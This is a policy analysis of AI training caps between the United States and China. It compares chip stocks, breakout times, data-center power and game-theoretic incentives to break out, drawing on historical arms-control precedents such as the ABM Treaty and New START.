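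Whether China can expand advanced chip production soon is uncertain. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cited reporting that Huawei's own fabs might together exceed SMIC's production in 2026, but in August 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class logic. CXMT is building a memory fab in Shanghai, which should start volume production in 2027, and an HBM packaging plant, due by the end of 2026. Nikkei reports a target of adding 500,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity by 2030, though a target is weak evidence of what factories will produce. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) expect much greater breakthroughs within three years, but the article, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives no production forecast to test.

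Epoch AI works through an optimistic case in which China starts two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. This is 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Epoch concludes that Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia.

With a fixed FLOP limit, however, absolute output matters as well as the ratio. One year's output at the middle of that range would exceed the 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025. Even Huawei's estimated 2026 output, once installed, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 38 days if every chip were equally useful for training.

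### Whose breakout capacity are the factories in Taiwan and Korea?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but they depend on Asian factories to make them. TSMC controls about 90% of advanced logic production and nearly all CoWoS packaging. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron took 18%.

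Normally, this capacity mostly serves the United States. American designers have booked nearly all the HBM, and US rules prohibit Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at foreign fabs. In a breakout, Washington would need the Taiwanese and South Korean governments to let shipments continue. Either might refuse, for the same reasons that a government hosting American data centers might refuse to cooperate. Samsung and SK Hynix also run some of their largest memory plants in China, which gives Beijing some influence over both companies.

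Losing deliveries would delay a short run less than those market shares suggest. Suppose the United States starts with 14.4 million H100-equivalents and would normally receive 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same as its share of the chips located so far. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 22 days with deliveries and 23 without, while a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 180 days with deliveries and 231 without. These figures leave out Google's and Amazon's chips and assume that every delivery goes straight into the run.

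Over several years the factories matter more, since without them the United States could not replace failed chips or keep its lead. It is trying to reduce this dependence. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, including logic and packaging plants. Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC is also building 13 advanced logic and packaging fabs in Taiwan. Logic chips made in Arizona would still need memory, most of which comes from South Korean companies.

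China also draws on Taiwanese factories. Huawei stored dies made there, and Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies were still ordering Huawei's network switches and data-center processors from TSMC in 2025. In a crisis China would probably lose this supply, and SMIC would have to use some of its scarce capacity to replace it.

An analyst could calculate American breakout time twice, once with chip deliveries from Taiwan and South Korea and once without. Counting Taiwanese and South Korean factories toward the American total without this check would assume that both governments would allow the deliveries. Foreign governments are less able to block production at China's own fabs, although these still rely on imported tools and probably on foreign parts and maintenance.

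### Power and buildings

Data-center capacity sets a separate limit on how many chips a state can run. If a state has N H100-equivalents available and P kilowatts of free server power, and each kilowatt can run e H100-equivalents, then the number it can use is:

usable chips = min(N, e × P)

By the figures used earlier, e is about 1.4 H100-equivalents per kilowatt for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so one million stored H100-equivalents would need about 710 megawatts. A state with only 200 megawatts free could run 280,000 of them and would have to leave the rest in storage or cut power to other uses. These figures exclude cooling, which would require more electricity.

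The United States needs far more power than China because it receives far more chips. Its 72% share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 16.6 million H100-equivalents, which would need nearly 12 gigawatts at Blackwell's efficiency. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would need only 0.6 gigawatts at the same efficiency, but its chips are less efficient. If they only matched Nvidia's A100, which is also a 7 nm chip, they would need 2.2 gigawatts. China could power several years of Huawei's output more easily than the United States could power one year of Nvidia's deliveries.

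China also equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, according to McGuire, who argues for strict chip controls. But national generation is a poor guide to how soon a particular data center can get power, because the site also needs transmission lines, transformers and a grid connection. In an emergency, a government could free electricity by cutting off factories or other customers, but this would help only sites where the grid could deliver it.

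American companies have built faster so far. They were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027, according to McGuire. The largest known Chinese sites have at most about a tenth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot get enough chips, so their low spending does not show that China builds slowly. If McGuire is right, China might be able to build data centers and connect power much faster once it had the chips to fill them. Some equipment would still be scarce. SMIC reported shortages in 2026 of power-management chips and parts for optical transceivers, which carry data between servers, as Chinese companies expanded their AI data centers.

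The two countries could therefore end up with different kinds of latent compute. If American companies receive chips faster than they can connect power, they will accumulate chips that sit unused until new sites open. China is more likely to have room for chips it does not yet own. In that case, a sudden supply of imported or stored chips would quickly raise China's usable computing power, while the same number added to an American stockpile might make little difference for months.

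Newer chips can ease a power shortage without a new building. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that held for training, a hall that runs 100,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell could run 540,000 of Rubin on the same electricity, although it might need different racks and cooling. The United States can buy Rubin chips, while Huawei depends on SMIC's older processes. A limit on data-center power would therefore leave the United States with more computing capacity per megawatt than China, and the difference would grow with each generation of Nvidia chips that China could not match.

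## Why equal training quotas can leave one side less secure

Suppose State A and State B from the worked example accept the same training cap. Their quotas are equal, but State A has five times as many chips and could finish a prohibited run sooner if the agreement collapsed. State B could reasonably call the agreement unequal. Its case has five premises:

1. The cap limits training runs but leaves chips, factories and data centers in place.
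2. The two states have unequal amounts of this capacity.
3. Either state may leave the agreement or cheat.
4. The faster state could finish a prohibited run before the slower one could match or stop it.
5. Finishing first would bring a lasting advantage.

If all five hold, the slower state will judge the agreement by breakout times and not by quotas.

### Unequal capacity and the freedom to leave

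No published proposal would remove the hardware. A limit on cluster speed, as in *A Narrow Path*, comes closest, but State A could match State B's full speed by connecting only 200 of its 1,000 clusters, and could then connect more.

Real capacities are also unequal. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents on its territory and China had about 1.8 million, a ratio of eight to one. Under the wider range of estimates for smuggled chips, the ratio could be anywhere from about five to one to more than eight to one. The state with more chips is not necessarily faster, though, because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips.

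Agreements can discourage states from leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains in a post about countries that stay outside the agreement that, under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters. Following this rule would leave the state without usable clusters for a race, but a state that ignored it could start training at once, and State A would need only 93 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

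### The head start

Let T_A and T_B be the two states' breakout times, and let d be the number of days State B takes to detect that State A has broken out. State A finishes on day T_A. If State B starts racing as soon as it detects the breakout, it finishes on day d + T_B. State A's head start is therefore:

H = d + T_B − T_A

State B could instead try to stop the run, for instance with sanctions or sabotage. It would have to detect the breakout, decide what to do and act, all in less than T_A days.

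The table applies both conditions with d = 30, first to a breakout by State A and then to one by State B. The earlier assumptions of 90 days of preparation and no new chips still apply.

| Size of run | State A's head start if it leaves first | Days State B has to stop it after detection | State B's head start if it leaves first | Days State A has to stop it after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
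| 10²⁷ FLOP | 43 days | 63 | 17 days | 77 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 163 days | 93 | None: State A finishes 103 days sooner | 227 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,363 days | 393 | None: State A finishes 1,303 days sooner | 1,727 |

A larger training run gives State B more time to intervene but leaves it further behind if the intervention fails. American negotiators wanted about a year to respond to an Iranian nuclear breakout. Only the largest run in the table would give State B that long.

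State A gains by leaving the agreement first, whatever the size of the training run. State B gains only if the run is smaller than about 2.25×10²⁷ FLOP, because a one-month head start then makes up for having fewer chips. For larger runs, State A could start a month late and still finish first.

The head start also understates how far behind State B would be, because State A would keep training after its first run. In 43 days, State A could perform 13 times the computation of the original 10²⁷ FLOP run. By the time State B matched the first model, State A could have trained a much larger one.

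State B has some ways to catch up sooner. If it kept a team and code ready and could prepare in 30 days instead of 90, it would finish the 10²⁷ run 17 days before State A, even after taking a month to notice the breakout. It might also steal the finished model. For the largest run, it could wait for better algorithms, which in the earlier example cut its delay from 1,333 days to about 535. The month lost to detection would then add no further delay, because State B would be waiting anyway.

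### How soon would the other side know?

The 30-day figure is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what inspectors can see. If State A expelled the inspectors, State B would know that day. If State A could do all its preparation within the rules, State B might notice nothing until the run began on day 90. State B would then have three days to stop a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and State A's head start would grow from 43 days to 103.

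Detection is even harder without inspectors. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data center but not the algorithms running in it. Spies inside the rival's leading project might supply that information.

Officials may also doubt the evidence. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior US officials still did not believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites this episode and predicts that there will be no similar physical evidence when a state first deploys a superintelligent system. Each day State B spends arguing over the evidence extends State A's head start and leaves State B less time to stop the run.

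The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it. Rivals would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they were unsure that sabotage would work, those with their own chips might quit the agreement and race too, which could end it.

### What China and the United States could each fear

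China's main worry would be the chips already in the United States. If each country could use every chip on its territory, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take the United States 113 days and China 275, including 90 days of preparation. If the United States left the agreement first and China noticed after 30 days, the United States would finish 192 days before China. If China left first and the United States noticed after 30 days, the United States would still finish 132 days before China.

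The United States has more reason to worry about the future. Its lead in chips grows from eight to one to almost twelve to one when the stocks above include the chips it should receive from Nvidia in 2026 and those Huawei should make. But the gap in breakout times for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP shrinks from 162 days to 114, because the American run would already be so short that more chips could save little time.

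This trend could continue for years under a cap that did not restrict chip production. Suppose that in 2030 China held 15 million H100-equivalents, about a year of Huawei's output in Epoch AI's optimistic case, and the United States held 100 million. China would need only 19 days longer than the United States to complete the same run. If China left the agreement first and Washington took 30 days to notice, China would finish 11 days ahead, despite having less than a sixth as many chips. Better algorithms would also shrink the gap in completion times.

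So the two governments would want different things from an agreement. China would benefit most from a limit on existing chips, and the United States from a limit on Chinese production.

Official figures offer only indirect evidence about these fears. The US Commerce Department's 2025 forecast of Chinese chip production and the Chinese government's reported total for national AI computing power describe capacity, not how either government would judge a training cap.

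### Do unequal gains prevent agreement?

International relations scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether states turn down mutually beneficial deals because a partner would gain more. Realists, who stress that no world government protects states from one another, think they often do. Neoliberal institutionalists accept that this anarchy hinders cooperation but believe international institutions can help states overcome it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that they had misunderstood why anarchy discourages cooperation. Realists think a state must worry about both cheating and what a partner might later do with a larger share of the gains.

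Snidal (1991, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*) agreed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states. He found that it matters much less when there are more than two states, or when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

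A training cap is close to the two-state case, since about 82% of AI computing capacity is in the United States or China. Researchers also dispute whether relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Snidal offered a further proof that they do in an exchange with Grieco and Powell (1993). Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the usual analysis depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

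A cap is a prisoner's dilemma if governments see the prohibited model as a valuable weapon, because each would most like to train it while the other abstains. If they think the model is dangerous but would rather build it than let a rival have it alone, each wants to comply as long as the other does, and the cap is a stag hunt. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thinks two states should usually be able to solve a stag hunt by communicating. Officials could therefore improve the chances of a cap by telling each other how dangerous they think the model is, provided they believe each other.

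Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than their preferences. On this view, State B could object to State A's faster breakout just because it believes State A could use the head start against it, even if State B is neither envious nor aggressive. If State A could do little harm with a head start, State B could accept the cap for the benefits it brings and ignore the difference in breakout speed.

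The stronger side can object too. In *Partners and rivals*, a model of collaboration in advanced technology, the stronger partner is worse off whenever its relative position declines. The United States might therefore oppose a cap that let China catch up, even if it could still break out faster than China.

These concerns would shape the negotiations, because equal quotas are one of many possible deals. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that states must first bargain over which treaty to adopt and then find a way to enforce it. State B could ask for a higher quota or a ceiling on State A's chips, while State A would presumably prefer a cap on training runs alone. Both would have more reason to hold out for good terms if they expected the treaty to last for decades.

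### Promises that are hard to keep

Good terms are of little use if State A will later have an incentive to break them. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Threatening to retaliate does not help, because the victim may not survive to carry out the threat.

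Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when a coming shift in power is large enough to cause a war. Suppose State A would win a war today with probability p, and its chance will soon rise by s. War destroys a share L of whatever the states are fighting over. If State B fights now, it can expect:

(1 − p) × (1 − L)

If it waits, it will have to give State A enough to keep it from fighting later. This leaves State B with:

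1 − (p + s) × (1 − L)

State B does better by fighting now if s × (1 − L) > L. This version assumes that both states care about the future almost as much as the present.

For example, suppose that each state has an even chance of winning a war today and that war destroys 20% of the stakes. State B can expect 40% of the total if it fights now. If State A's chance of winning will rise by 30 percentage points, State B can expect only 36% by waiting, so it fights. If the rise is 20 points, State B can expect 44% by waiting, so it stays at peace. The threshold between peace and war is a rise of 25 points, where State B can expect the same share from either choice.

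In this model, State B attacks even though it knows exactly what State A wants and how strong State A is. Fearon points out that such a state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

Powell applies the same reasoning to first-strike advantages. A state that chooses to bargain gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which in effect shifts power to the opponent. Staying in a training cap carries a similar risk, because State A could break out first on any day that State B complies.

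Powell's model may describe the collapse of a cap better than the start of a war. If war would destroy half the stakes or more, as a nuclear war surely would, no shift in power is large enough to make it worthwhile. Breaking out of a training cap would do much less damage. If the two states together lost 10% of what is at stake through sanctions and lost AI services, an advantage of about 11 percentage points from moving first would be enough to undo the agreement. This is only an analogy, because the model is about fighting, but it suggests that two nuclear powers could remain at peace and still be unable to keep a cap.

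In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength. In his basic model, states can negotiate over the resources that determine who would win a war, and they never fight, however large the coming shift in power. By the same logic, State A could make its promise under a training cap credible by giving up chips. It might want to do so if it feared that State B would otherwise attack or refuse to sign.

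Three of the obstacles Chadefaux describes would apply to AI chips. His basic model assumes that the resources are useful only in war, but chips also earn money and run public services. Third parties can interfere, and the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Domestic politics can make concessions harder, and private companies own most of the chips in both countries.

States can also give up chips in small steps, which should make bargaining easier. In a model of Fearon's that Powell describes, two states trade territory bit by bit and never fight, as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can fail if the next concession, such as a mountain pass, would sharply improve one side's chances in a war. The same problem would arise with AI if a dangerous ability appeared abruptly once training passed a certain size.

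These arguments depend on shifts in power that may be uncommon. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". A breakout would shift power through technology rather than ordinary growth, but their finding is still a reason to ask for strong evidence before assuming that one training run would transform the balance of power.

Leaders may not reason like the states in these models either. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, Fearon does not find them arguing that one side would inevitably attack because of it. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Similarly, unequal breakout times might not end a cap on their own, but they could make every dispute over inspections more dangerous.

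### Would the slower side be safer without a cap?

The five premises imply that a cap can leave State B less secure than State A, but not that State B would be safer without one. Without a cap, State A can begin the same run today, with the same advantage in chips.

Suppose both states would start racing immediately if they had no agreement. State A would finish T_B − T_A days before State B. If they sign a cap and State A later breaks out, its lead is d + T_B − T_A, where d is the number of days State B takes to notice. If each state's chip stock is the same with or without the cap, the cap lengthens State A's lead only by d. In return, State B gets the chance that State A never breaks out.

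Let q be the probability that State A breaks out of the cap. If State B wants to minimize the expected length of State A's head start, it should accept the cap when:

q < (T_B − T_A) / (d + T_B − T_A)

| Size of run | Gap in a race without a cap | State A's head start after breaking a cap | State B should accept if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 13 days | 43 days | 31% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 133 days | 163 days | 82% |
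| 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,333 days | 1,363 days | 98% |

A state that is far behind therefore gains the most from a cap and risks little by trusting it. In the case with the largest run, State B should sign even if it thinks State A will almost certainly cheat. In the case with the smallest run, the two states would be nearly level in an open race, so a surprise breakout would do State B more harm relative to that race.

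These percentages are too favorable to the cap in some respects. They are based on the assumptions that State A would certainly race without an agreement and that State B would prepare as quickly after years of compliance as it could today. If State B's teams broke up under the cap while State A's stayed together, State A's head start would be longer. State B might also have good reason to prefer a race if it expected to overtake State A.

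Inspections can also make a country less secure by exposing secrets that it could keep in an uncapped race. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan knew that its army was stronger than Russia believed. Fearon explains that Japan could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have reduced its chance of winning. China might similarly hesitate to declare smuggled chips or the location of its data centers, because the United States could seek to cut off the supply or attack the sites.

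China is probably still better off with a training cap than without one. A cap would not fix China's chip shortage, but it would keep the United States from using most of its new chips to train larger models unless it broke the agreement.

An equal cap would require the United States to give up more than China. A race lets the United States use its advantage now, while a cap set below its current models could let China catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly thinks a halt by the leading country alone would fail, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. A cap that binds both countries prevents the second-place country from continuing past the limit, but not from catching up.

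### Would finishing first bring a lasting advantage?

A head start matters only if State A can use it before State B catches up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that other countries could no longer effectively constrain it. Its economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, or it might invent new weapons or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could then break any earlier promise without fear of punishment.

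Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are more doubtful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, they argued that nuclear deterrence would still protect a state with weaker AI as long as it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy noted that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

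To remove that protection, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defenses good enough to make retaliation ineffective. AI might help with any of these, for example by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to track submarines.

But an attacker would have to find every submarine at once. Winter-Levy pointed out that the search would cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar barely works underwater, and that one surviving submarine might carry up to 200 warheads. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cited research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI system that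 claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

Both experts stressed that they were uncertain, and their case is weakest if AI progress is very fast, because countermeasures take time to build. A temporary advantage is possible even without AI, since the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally can also take little reassurance from their argument.

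The Modern War Institute essay allows that superintelligence might produce a weapon that could overwhelm any defense. But it describes how AI could also help the side that is hiding, for example by directing underwater drones that imitate submarines, so any lead might be brief and hard to recognize. The essay cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's argument that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy. A state with a better model might therefore wait a long time for most of the benefits.

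What State A could do with its head start depends on how long it lasts. In 43 days, it would have to test its model, use it to design weapons or sensors, and then build and deploy them. It might manage a cyberattack in that time, but probably not a global network for tracking submarines. In 1,363 days it could do far more, but State B would have the same time to add launchers, decoys and submarines, none of which require an equally good model. The assumption that the advantage would last is therefore weakest for the training runs that a state could finish soonest.

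Even if deterrence held, State B could lose a great deal. State A might take over export markets, break into computer networks or gain an edge in conventional weapons, all without threatening State B's survival. These losses could justify hard bargaining over the terms of a cap, but they are a much weaker reason to reject it or to fight.

If MIRI is right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, neither the first state to finish nor a rival that caught up would gain anything. State B would then have no reason to care about the head start, only about whether it could stop State A's run within T_A days. State A would have the same interest in stopping State B. Both states would be in more danger if each could break out in 93 days than if one needed 423 days and the other 1,757.

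## Earlier arms agreements that limited weapons but not the capacity to build them

In at least four earlier negotiations, over soldiers, missile defenses, warheads and bomb material, governments argued about capacity that the limits would leave unrestricted. Governments negotiating a training cap would have the same argument.

| Case | Limited, or meant to be | Left free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
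| League of Nations talks, from 1926 | Peacetime forces | Industry, raw materials and population | No agreement |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Interceptors, launchers and large radars | Factories, and early-warning radars at the border | Lasted about 30 years |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and launchers | Stored warheads and spare room on missiles | Lasted 15 years |
| Proposed ban on producing bomb material | New production | Existing stocks | Talks blocked |

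### France and "war potential"

The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's forces after the First World War, and the victors told Germany that its disarmament would hasten a general reduction in arms. In 1926 a Preparatory Commission of the League of Nations met in Geneva to plan a conference on that reduction, but its members soon disagreed about what to count.

Joseph Paul-Boncour, the French delegate, wanted the limits to take account of "war potential", which included a country's manpower and industry. Viscount Cecil, for Britain, wanted to limit peacetime forces. France had the stronger army, but Germany had more people and heavy industry, so France had reason to fear that Germany could rearm quickly.

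Accounts conflict over who won the argument. A British correspondent quoted in Papers Past's *Disarmament No Nearer* thought France had won in May 1926, with votes from Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy. In June, according to the UK Parliament's record, Lord Parmoor read the House of Lords an extract from the Commission's report, in which the Commission considered it impracticable "at the present time" to limit a country's ultimate war strength, but possible to limit forces ready for use without mobilization. In October, the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) relayed news that the Commission had endorsed the French view over British and American objections.

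France seems to have won recognition that war potential should be considered, but no limit on it. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) capped the average number of people serving each day in a country's armed forces but did not cap factories.

One obstacle was that nobody could define the limits of war potential. Britain argued that the term covered raw materials, factories and the whole population, according to Papers Past's *League of Nations*. When military experts tried to define "armaments" in 1926, the French proposed including birth rates and agricultural machinery, and the Dutch added fog and pigs, if Time's mocking report is accurate.

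The disarmament conference finally opened in 1932. Germany walked out the following year, and the governments never agreed on a convention.

The dispute over war potential was probably not the main reason. France insisted in a memorandum that it could not reduce its forces further without a security guarantee, which the United States would not give (Time's *Arms and the French*). In a 1929 League debate, a speaker defending France blamed the delay on insecurity and a separate dispute about navies (Papers Past).

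Some French officials may not have wanted an agreement at all. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archival evidence supporting a contemporary's claim that those who devised France's 1932 plan "did not mean to disarm at all". Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, had already complained in a 1926 telegram to Washington that the French were trying to regain a position of leadership and were filling the press with claims of obstruction. The French government could have made war potential a demand because it expected others to refuse. But the speaker in 1929 also said that France had pressed hardest for limits on war material, which would be odd if it only wanted delay.

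Under a training cap that didn't limit chip production, the United States would be in a position like France's, ahead at the start but with reason to fear how fast its rival could grow. But chips are much easier to count than war potential, because analysts can express most of them in H100-equivalents. Negotiators would have a measurement problem more like France's if one side also wanted to count electricity, engineers or the factories that make parts for other factories.

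### The ABM Treaty and the slowest component

A defense against ballistic missiles needs interceptors, launchers and radars to track incoming warheads. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. In an area protecting missile silos, a country could have up to 100 launchers, 100 interceptors, two large phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) and 18 smaller radars, according to the treaty text published by National Academies Press.

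Other rules addressed how quickly a country could exceed these numbers. The treaty banned rapidly reloadable launchers and interceptors with several warheads, according to a summary by NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. Countries could build more radars to warn of an attack, but only along their borders and facing outward. According to the explanation published with the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, this was because a radar in that position would not contribute to an effective defense of the interior.

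Negotiators restricted large radars because both sides recognized that they took the longest to build, according to Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a secret memo that two American officials wrote in September 1988. This is an American account from 16 years after the treaty, but it fits the rules well. If a country builds all three components at the same time, its breakout time is:

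T = max(T_radars, T_launchers, T_interceptors)

In a hypothetical missile defence system, radars take five years to build, interceptors two and launchers one, with all three built at the same time. A country starting with nothing needs five years. Halving its rate of interceptor production would not delay it, because the interceptors would still be ready in four. If it already has the radars, it needs only two years, even if it has no interceptors. This is why a half-finished radar could worry an opponent more than a stockpile of interceptors.

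In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a 30-story radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States said it was an early-warning radar in a place where the ABM Treaty forbade one. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, and an internal Soviet paper in the National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, cited a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including former defense secretary Robert McNamara, also rejected the Soviet explanation, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2019).

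*Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 analysis in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that the ABM Treaty had succeeded in one respect, because the violation was apparent long before it could matter militarily. It also described a scenario in which Moscow would stop work a few months before completion and threaten a rapid breakout to win concessions. Moscow did try to trade the radar in July 1988, when it offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

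Washington wanted the radar removed without such conditions. Nitze and Timbie set two tests for a settlement. The site must no longer be able to give early warning, and building a radar there must again take as long as negotiators had assumed in 1972. Both antennas and the buildings that held them would therefore have to be removed, but the power supply and some support structures might stay. The two governments were in effect bargaining over breakout time, which depended on how much of the site was left standing.

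Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take the radar down unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviets began dismantling it in 1990.

The treaty's design helps explain why Americans noticed the radar early, but Moscow probably gave it up for political reasons. The Soviet Union was trying to clear the way for a treaty on strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and Shevardnadze presented the admission as part of a policy of correcting mistakes. One ambassador had earlier called the dispute a matter of "face" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). The site may not have been part of a plan for breakout. An account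 quoted by Arms Control Wonk says nobody at the time could have imagined the trouble it would cause.

The radar rules also did not prevent a country from openly leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew in June 2002 and then built missile defenses in Alaska and California.

Large radars were unusually easy to limit because they were slow to build, impossible to hide and of little use to civilians. Chip factories are also slow to build and hard to hide, but the civilian economy needs their chips.

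### New START and the room left on missiles

The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. START I was signed in 1991 and expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to 800 launchers, including those not deployed. This last limit was meant to prevent a quick breakout, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

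The treaty left each country free to keep warheads in storage and to deploy missiles that carried fewer than they could hold. Putting stored warheads back on missiles is called uploading. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each country could add:

| Weapons | Added by the United States | Added by Russia | American timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Slow; reloading 50 empty silos would take several years |
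| Submarine missiles | 400–500 (800–900 at full load) | 200–300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons stored at bomber bases |

If both countries loaded every warhead they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The Federation considers this very unlikely. Submarines would have to return to port in turn, and a fully loaded submarine could no longer fire a small number of warheads at one target. Some American land-based missiles would also need new hardware to carry several warheads, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

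Counting missiles alone, the lower submarine figure gives the United States 800 to 900 extra warheads and Russia 600 to 700. Both governments accepted the treaty despite this gap and extended it for five years in 2021. Most later complaints were about other things. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee called the extension "naive" in 2023 because they thought Russia could not be trusted. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, mainly over American support for Ukraine. US officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but they found no large-scale activity above the limits.

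In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told senators that Russia could "sprint ahead" in uploading warheads if the United States ignored the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. She argued for keeping the limits because Russia could break out of them faster than the United States.

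New START expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the US representative said China might reach parity in four or five years and was the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not stopped making bomb material, according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research center. China responded to such demands by saying that its forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level.

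Diplomacy since then has produced little. American officials met Russian and Chinese representatives in Geneva in February, according to Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). By August, the American and Russian governments had no dialogue on the subject, a source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that there were still no negotiations. It proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council freeze their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Such a pledge would not remove their capacity to add them.

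Stored warheads are closely analogous to stored chips, and launchers to data centers. The main difference is that a few hundred more warheads would have changed little, because each side already had enough deployed to retaliate after an attack, while a state that broke out of a training cap might gain a capability its rival did not have at all.

### The ban that would freeze unequal stocks

Since 1993 the UN General Assembly has supported negotiating a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would ban new production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The main dispute is over whether the treaty should also cover existing stocks. A 1995 compromise called the Shannon mandate let any state raise the issue during the talks, but did not require the treaty to cover those stocks.

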